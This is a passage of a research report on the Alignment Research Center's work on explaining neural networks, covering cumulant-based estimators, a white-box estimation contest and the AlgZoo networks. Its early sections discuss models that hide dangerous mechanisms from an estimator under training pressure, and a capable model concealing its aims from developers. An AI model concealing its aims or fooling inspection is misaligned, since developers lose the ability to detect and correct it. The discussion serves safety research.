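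The result therefore does not refute ARC's conjectures, but it limits what recording the training process can achieve. A dishonest trainer's records would reveal a weak point, but an honest trainer's would not, because no step of the training calculated one. An explanation might correctly predict how often such pairs occur without helping anyone find them, which would not be enough for a guarantee about every possible input.

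Most other recent results on hidden structure concern deliberate tampering. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published proof, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that ordinary gradient descent can write a mechanism into the weights that is infeasible to recover.

### When training works against the explanation

ARC's plan may make gradient descent act as an adversary. In Winer's account, developers would use an explanation to estimate how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Training could lower the estimate by removing the dangerous behavior or by changing it in a way that the estimator misses, so Winer wants an estimator that remains accurate under this pressure. He also distinguishes models from the natural world because training has optimized models to look good to people, and may have optimized them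 to fool people, while nothing has optimized nature to do either.

The strength of the pressure matters. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 finished models contain a dangerous mechanism, and an inspection detects 99 of them. Discarding those 99 leaves 900 safe models and one dangerous one, so choosing among finished models helps a great deal. Using the inspection result as part of the loss is riskier, because each of perhaps millions of updates can then exploit a small error in the inspection, even if no one intends it.

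Concealment may also survive training without any such pressure. Matolcsi argued in the discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that a preference for simple models does not necessarily remove scheming. A hidden aim that leaves the model's performance unchanged does not raise the loss, so training does not directly select against it.

A sufficiently capable model might also have a reason to conceal its aims if its developers would reject them. The training process would then contain a designer, the model itself. We cannot judge how likely this is from the theorems about parities and special starting weights, because it depends on the model's aims and abilities.

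### Evidence that would change minds

ARC's critics would have a much stronger case if explanation fell further behind training as networks grew, even with a complete record of every update. A single unexplained network would be weaker evidence, because researchers may not have found the right method. The most convincing evidence would be a proof that anyone who could explain typical networks from some ordinary training setup could also break an established cryptographic assumption. Bogdanov and colleagues have such a proof for weak points in a frozen random layer, and they suspect that their findings extend to other kinds of compressing layer. An extension to a layer whose weights gradient descent had substantially changed would bear directly on ARC's bet.

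Christiano says he would become meaningfully more optimistic if someone found an automatic way to strengthen the Fermat test without using any facts about numbers. He chose primality testing because it seems the most hopeless case. A proof of Abbe and Sandon's conjecture about random starting weights would give less reason for optimism, since it would limit which functions training can learn but not how the weights represent them. A stronger reason would be a theorem that, when training takes small steps from random weights, an explanation can always be updated as the weights change, with a similar amount of computation.

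Experiments could also show whether training against an estimator causes networks to hide mechanisms from it. Researchers could train two sets of small networks on the same task, using the estimator's output as part of the loss for only one set, and then compare the estimates with the results of testing every input. If the errors grew only in the set trained against the estimator, ordinary training would look fairly safe, and the danger would come from how developers used the explanations. If the errors grew just as fast in both sets, the estimator would be failing even on networks that weren't trained against it.

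## What attempts to explain actual networks have shown

Most of the evidence so far comes from untrained networks, whose weights are random. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats these as its base case because a method that fails on random weights is unlikely to work on trained ones.

### Wide networks with random weights

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose input, output and hidden layers all have width *n*. The weights are independent normal draws with variance 2/*n*, and the inputs are standard normal. The estimator takes the weights of one network and estimates the average of each output over all inputs. Averaging over the random weights as well would give zero for every output, because the last layer's weights are as likely to be negative as positive. The estimator therefore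 has to calculate how the given network differs from the typical one.

The method, a refined form of cumulant propagation, does not run the network. The sums entering the first hidden layer are exactly normal, and a ReLU turns a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ into one with mean 0.40σ, so the averages after one layer are easy to calculate. The next layer adds up *n* of these outputs, giving sums that are nearly normal but slightly lopsided and dependent on one another. Cumulants of third and higher order measure these departures, because they are zero for a normal distribution.

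Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants by a simple exact rule. The method writes the activation function as a series of polynomials, combines the terms with the incoming cumulants, and drops terms beyond a chosen order *K*.

Dropping terms is safe when they are small. Two different units in a layer of large width *n* typically have a covariance of around 1/√*n*, or about 0.06 at width 256, and the dropped terms contain higher powers of it. But a unit's covariance with itself does not shrink as the layer gets wider, so careless truncation would leave an error that widening the layer could not remove. Wu and colleagues therefore separately handle terms in which the same unit appears more than once.

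Tracking cumulants up to order *K* gives a squared error of roughly 1/*n*^*K*. The amount of computation rises quickly with *K*. At width 256, a full table of third-order cumulants has 16.8 million entries. Wu and colleagues found that storing such tables in a factored form reduces computation by another factor of *n*. Random sampling needs about *n*²/ε² operations to reach a squared error of ε². They prove that, for networks of any fixed depth, their best algorithm needs only about *n*/ε² operations when ε² is at most on the order of 1/*n*². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but most of their experiments used ReLU.

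In networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the algorithms beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Compute here is measured in arithmetic operations. ARC notes that its programs often took longer to run than sampling did, because nobody had seriously tried to optimize them for the hardware.

The advantage is larger for rare events. With about as much computation as *N* sampling runs, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30%. If *N* is a million and an event happens once in 100 million runs, sampling has about a 1% chance of producing the event even once, and otherwise estimates its probability as zero.

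The method's main weakness is depth. For a network with *L* hidden layers of width *n*, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of a *K*th-order estimate, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (*L*/*n*)^*K*. If the constant is 1 and the bound is tight, a third-order estimate at width 256 is as accurate as averaging 262,144 random runs for a network with four hidden layers, but only 512 runs for a network with 32. The real constants will change these numbers, but the method clearly needs the width to be much larger than the number of layers.

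Because the estimates are differentiable, Wu and colleagues could also use them to train one network to imitate a random network of a different width. They lowered the estimated difference between the two without drawing samples, and this worked, but no better than ordinary training.

### Products of random factors

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tested related methods on problems that do not look like neural networks. Each problem in its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* is to estimate the average of a product of many simple random factors.

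One of them is to count the solutions of a random logic puzzle. Suppose there are 20 true-or-false variables and 40 random conditions, each ruling out one of the eight possible combinations of values for three variables. If the conditions were independent, about 2²⁰ × (7/8)⁴⁰ ≈ 5,000 assignments would satisfy them all. The true count for a particular puzzle differs because the conditions share variables.

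ARC's method adds the conditions one at a time. After each one, it simplifies its description of the remaining assignments, since an exact description would soon become too large. Later conditions are drawn at random from a known distribution, so one can calculate in advance which features of the description will matter most to the final count and discard the rest.

ARC reports that its method roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors, both on this problem and at estimating the probability that every output of a random one-layer ReLU network is active. The method does less well on permanents of random matrices of 0s and 1s. It has mostly succeeded where the factors are highly symmetric. ARC released these results as working notes.

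Neither project needs an explanation π, because training has not put any structure into these objects for π to describe. The estimator G can work directly from the random numbers. The results therefore support one part of the matching sampling principle, that a mechanistic estimator can compete with sampling, but they don't test whether anyone can find π.

### A contest on deeper networks

In June 2026, ARC opened the random-network problem to outsiders with a contest for programs that estimate a network's average outputs from its weights (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The host, AIcrowd, counts arithmetic operations so that faster hardware gives no advantage. It scores entries by squared error, where lower is better, and reduces the score of those that use less than the full compute budget. Entrants may use any method, including sampling,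 but ARC expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

So far, the best methods have varied with the depth of the network. In the warm-up round the networks had eight hidden layers, and the leading entries appeared to be variants of ARC's own cumulant method, combined with small trained networks that corrected its estimates. The next round, Phase 1, kept the width at 256 but raised the depth to 32 layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in that round tended to be variations of sampling.

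Doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases doubles its output, so only the input's direction needs to be sampled. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) replaced random draws with a fixed set of directions spread very evenly over the sphere, using the same set for every network. The squared error was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the contest's random-sampling reference. With the discount for unused computation, the score was 4.2 times better than the reference.

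Such a method isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense, because it runs the network and assumes that the directions it tries are representative of those it doesn't try. It analyzes the weights only to reduce the computation in those runs, for example by skipping units that are almost never active.

jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, surveyed the entrants' public write-ups with help from a language model. The survey is unofficial and its figures come from the participants, but it gives the most detailed picture of what they tried. It includes a comparison between a basic analytic method and plain sampling with the same amount of computation. At 12 layers the analytic method won at every width tested. The depth at which sampling caught up was below 24 layers at width 64 and at least 48 layers at width 1,024. At the Phase 1 setting of 256 by 32, the two were about equal.

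The size of the budget also favored sampling. Phase 1 allowed enough computation for about 65,000 ordinary runs of each network. By the survey's figures, an entry from Team Puffi that used no sampling had a squared error of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ after roughly half a billion operations. The same computation would cover only about 120 ordinary runs, whose squared error would be more than 100 times larger. But the analytic method had no good way to use the rest of the budget, while samplers could keep running the network. This is a real shortcoming because the matching sampling principle requires G to match random sampling at every level of precision, although it does not require G to match sampling at carefully placed points.

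The analytic methods can still improve quickly. The same entry changed how the fourth-order cumulants are compressed, which cut the error at layer 32 by 77% compared with ARC's third-order method on the same networks. Another entry analyzed the first nine layers mechanistically and used the result to correct a sampling estimate for the last layer, which reduced the squared error by about 18%.

Nobody has publicly explained the best remaining score on the Phase 1 leaderboard. jamesrahenry puts its squared error at about a fifth of that from the evenly spread directions. Another entrant claims to have proved that, in the limit of very wide networks, no other fixed set of the same number of directions, with nonnegative weights, could improve on them by more than about 0.02%. If so, the leading method must do something different, perhaps adapting its directions or their weights to each network.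 The organizers removed two entries with even lower errors, which no published technique could account for.

As of October 7, 2026, AIcrowd has not announced the winners of either phase. It will accept Phase 2 entries until October 17, and one participant expects an announcement on November 15. The organizers made the Phase 2 networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep so that cumulant methods would be more competitive. A win for those methods would therefore be good evidence about wide networks but would not solve the Phase 1 problem with depth.

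### A proof about networks that combine permutations

People have sometimes explained the learned structure in trained networks by hand. In a 2024 paper, Wilson Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross studied small networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine two elements of a finite group. Their main example was the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the one that results from doing both in turn.

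Earlier researchers had proposed different accounts of how such networks work. Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross gave a more complete account and tested it by turning it into a proof. Their program reads a network's weights, uses the proposed structure to take shortcuts, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs also gives such a guarantee, without needing an explanation. Their program took about a third as long, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on this group. They could not get useful guarantees from the earlier accounts alone.

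A proved bound is a demanding test of an explanation. If the explanation is wrong or leaves out too much, the bound is weak or the proof is as slow as checking every case. But the proof must also allow for the worst possible effect of everything it approximates, so a low bound on one of the other networks could mean that the network works differently, or only that the approximation errors were too large to bound tightly.

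In this example, people were able to find the explanation, but they needed several papers to do so for one family of very simple networks. We can infer little from this about how difficult an automatic search would be. ARC later studied even smaller networks and replaced the proved bound with an estimate, which doesn't have to assume that the neglected details all combine in the worst possible way.

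### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. ARC has worked longest on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Such a network reads *n* numbers one at a time. After each number, it updates *d* hidden units by

*h* ← ReLU(*W*ʰʰ*h* + *W*ʰⁱ*x*),

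where *x* is the new number and the *W*s are learned weights. At the end, another set of weights turns the hidden units into one score for each position, and the highest score is the network's answer.

ARC counts an estimate of a network's accuracy as an explanation if someone deduced it from the weights. For example, before doing any analysis, one might estimate that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time. This estimate is mechanistic but very poor, so ARC needs ways to score explanations.

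One score compares the estimate's squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. The other, surprise accounting, counts the bits of unexplained luck that remain. A check that had an even chance of failing adds one bit when it succeeds, and less likely successes add more. ARC adds these bits to any surprise that remains in the network's accuracy after the explanation. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights.

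The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes in detail takes two numbers as input and has two hidden units and 10 parameters. It gives the wrong answer for about one in 13,000 inputs. In a handmade version with weights of 1 and −1, the hidden units contain ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₀) and ReLU(*x*₀ − *x*₁) after both numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, have been processed. Which unit is positive depends on which number is larger. With the inputs 3 and 5, the hidden units end up as 2 and 0, and the network correctly outputs the position of the smaller number, 3.

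The trained network does almost the same thing. The difference between its two scores is a linear function of the inputs within each of six regions of the plane. In four regions, the signs and sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes in a thin wedge where the two inputs are nearly equal. The width of the wedge gives the error rate, about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000.

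That calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision. ARC's surprise score counts 14 bits for checking the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them, 4 bits for the four easy regions, and 22 bits for the two near-equalities. Training plausibly had to select for the total of 40 bits, so ARC regards the network as fully understood.

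This approach checks every region separately, and the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length. The next network reads three numbers and has four hidden units and 32 parameters. ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. Its estimate roughly matches the result from sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less understands the network, though it is less sure than it was about the smaller one.

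### The 432-parameter network

The third network has 16 hidden units, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. Alignment Research Center researchers and their collaborators have put substantial effort into explaining it but have not fully succeeded.

They did find recognizable parts. One hidden unit approximately stores the largest of the numbers before the latest one, or zero if that is larger. Another stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. Three more each store a maximum minus the latest number. Two of these maximums each leave out a different recent number, and the third covers all the numbers so far. Leaving out one number at a time is useful because the maximum falls only when the largest number is left out, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden units that is right 99% of the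 time.

The analysis covers five of the 16 hidden units. Most of the other 11 are too densely connected to one another to separate in this way, and ARC could not match them with units in the handmade network. The descriptions of the five are only approximate, with larger errors for more complicated units. So ARC has a good idea of an algorithm that solves the task, and evidence that the network uses part of it, but cannot derive the 95.3% figure from the weights.

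Sampling is hard to match here because one pass through the network takes only about 3,000 multiplications, and 10,000 passes estimate the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to match sampling on this network, or on most of the larger ones in the collection. Because a single estimate could be right by luck, ARC asks for a method that remains accurate on average when someone adds noise to the weights or retrains the network from other seeds.

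In August 2026, in the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be "a huge milestone". He added that he did not think any other approach to mechanistic interpretability could handle them either. ARC's analyses of the two smallest networks do not meet his standard, because people produced them by hand and he wants methods that scale to frontier models.

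A commenter replied that he had already solved the 432-parameter network. According to a summary he had an AI model write, his tool calculates an accuracy of 0.953019 from the weights, exactly the figure he got by sampling. The code was in a private repository, and there is no sign that anyone at ARC has checked it. The exact match is a reason for caution. Even a million random runs would leave an uncertainty of about 0.0002, so two independent figures would rarely agree to six decimal places. The tool may have sorted the errors in a set of sampled runs into categories instead of predicting how many there would be. To meet ARC's challenge, he would have to show that his method is as accurate as sampling on altered copies of the network, using the same amount of computation.

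### Is the search hard, or are the methods immature?

Small trained networks are in some ways harder for ARC's methods than large ones, so ARC's difficulty with a 432-parameter network doesn't show that its methods would fail on a model with a trillion. Cumulant propagation relies on wide layers, in which the units are only weakly correlated. With 16 units, the typical covariance of 1/√*n* is 0.25, compared with 0.06 for 256 units, and the ten steps in which the network reads its input are comparable to ten layers. If the conjectured bound for random networks roughly holds here, each further order of cumulants would reduce the squared error by less than half while multiplying the computation many times. Running such a small network also takes very little compute, which helps the competing method, sampling.

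One control would be to apply the estimator to the same architecture with random weights. If it cannot match sampling there either, we can infer little about learned structure from its failure on the trained network. If it matches sampling on random weights but not after training, something that training added caused the failure.

Even then, the problem could be that no one has found the right π, or that G could not use it. The handmade network with 22 hidden units could help separate these possibilities, because its designers know how it works. They could write the design into π and see whether G matches sampling. If G failed even with a correct explanation, researchers would have to improve the estimator before a better search could help.

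If G succeeded, someone could continue training the handmade network by gradient descent and try to correct π after every step. Comparing the compute needed for each correction with the compute needed for the training step would directly measure whether explanations can keep up with training, as ARC hopes. The test would be easier than the real problem because it starts from a readable design, so a failure would be more informative than a success.

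For networks trained from scratch, researchers could run the search twice, once with the full training record and once with only the final weights. If the record made no difference across many networks, ARC would lose its main reason for thinking its problem is easier than explaining a finished network.

The most useful comparison would be how much computation a successful search needs, relative to training, as *d* and *n* increase. AlgZoo already contains networks of several sizes for each task, so researchers can measure this once an automatic method works on the smallest. Immature methods should improve as people work on them, as the analytic methods did during the contest, but if the search itself is hard, the computation it needs would keep growing faster than the computation needed for training. ARC cannot yet make this measurement, because its only successes are on networks with 10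 and 32 parameters, and people found those explanations by hand.
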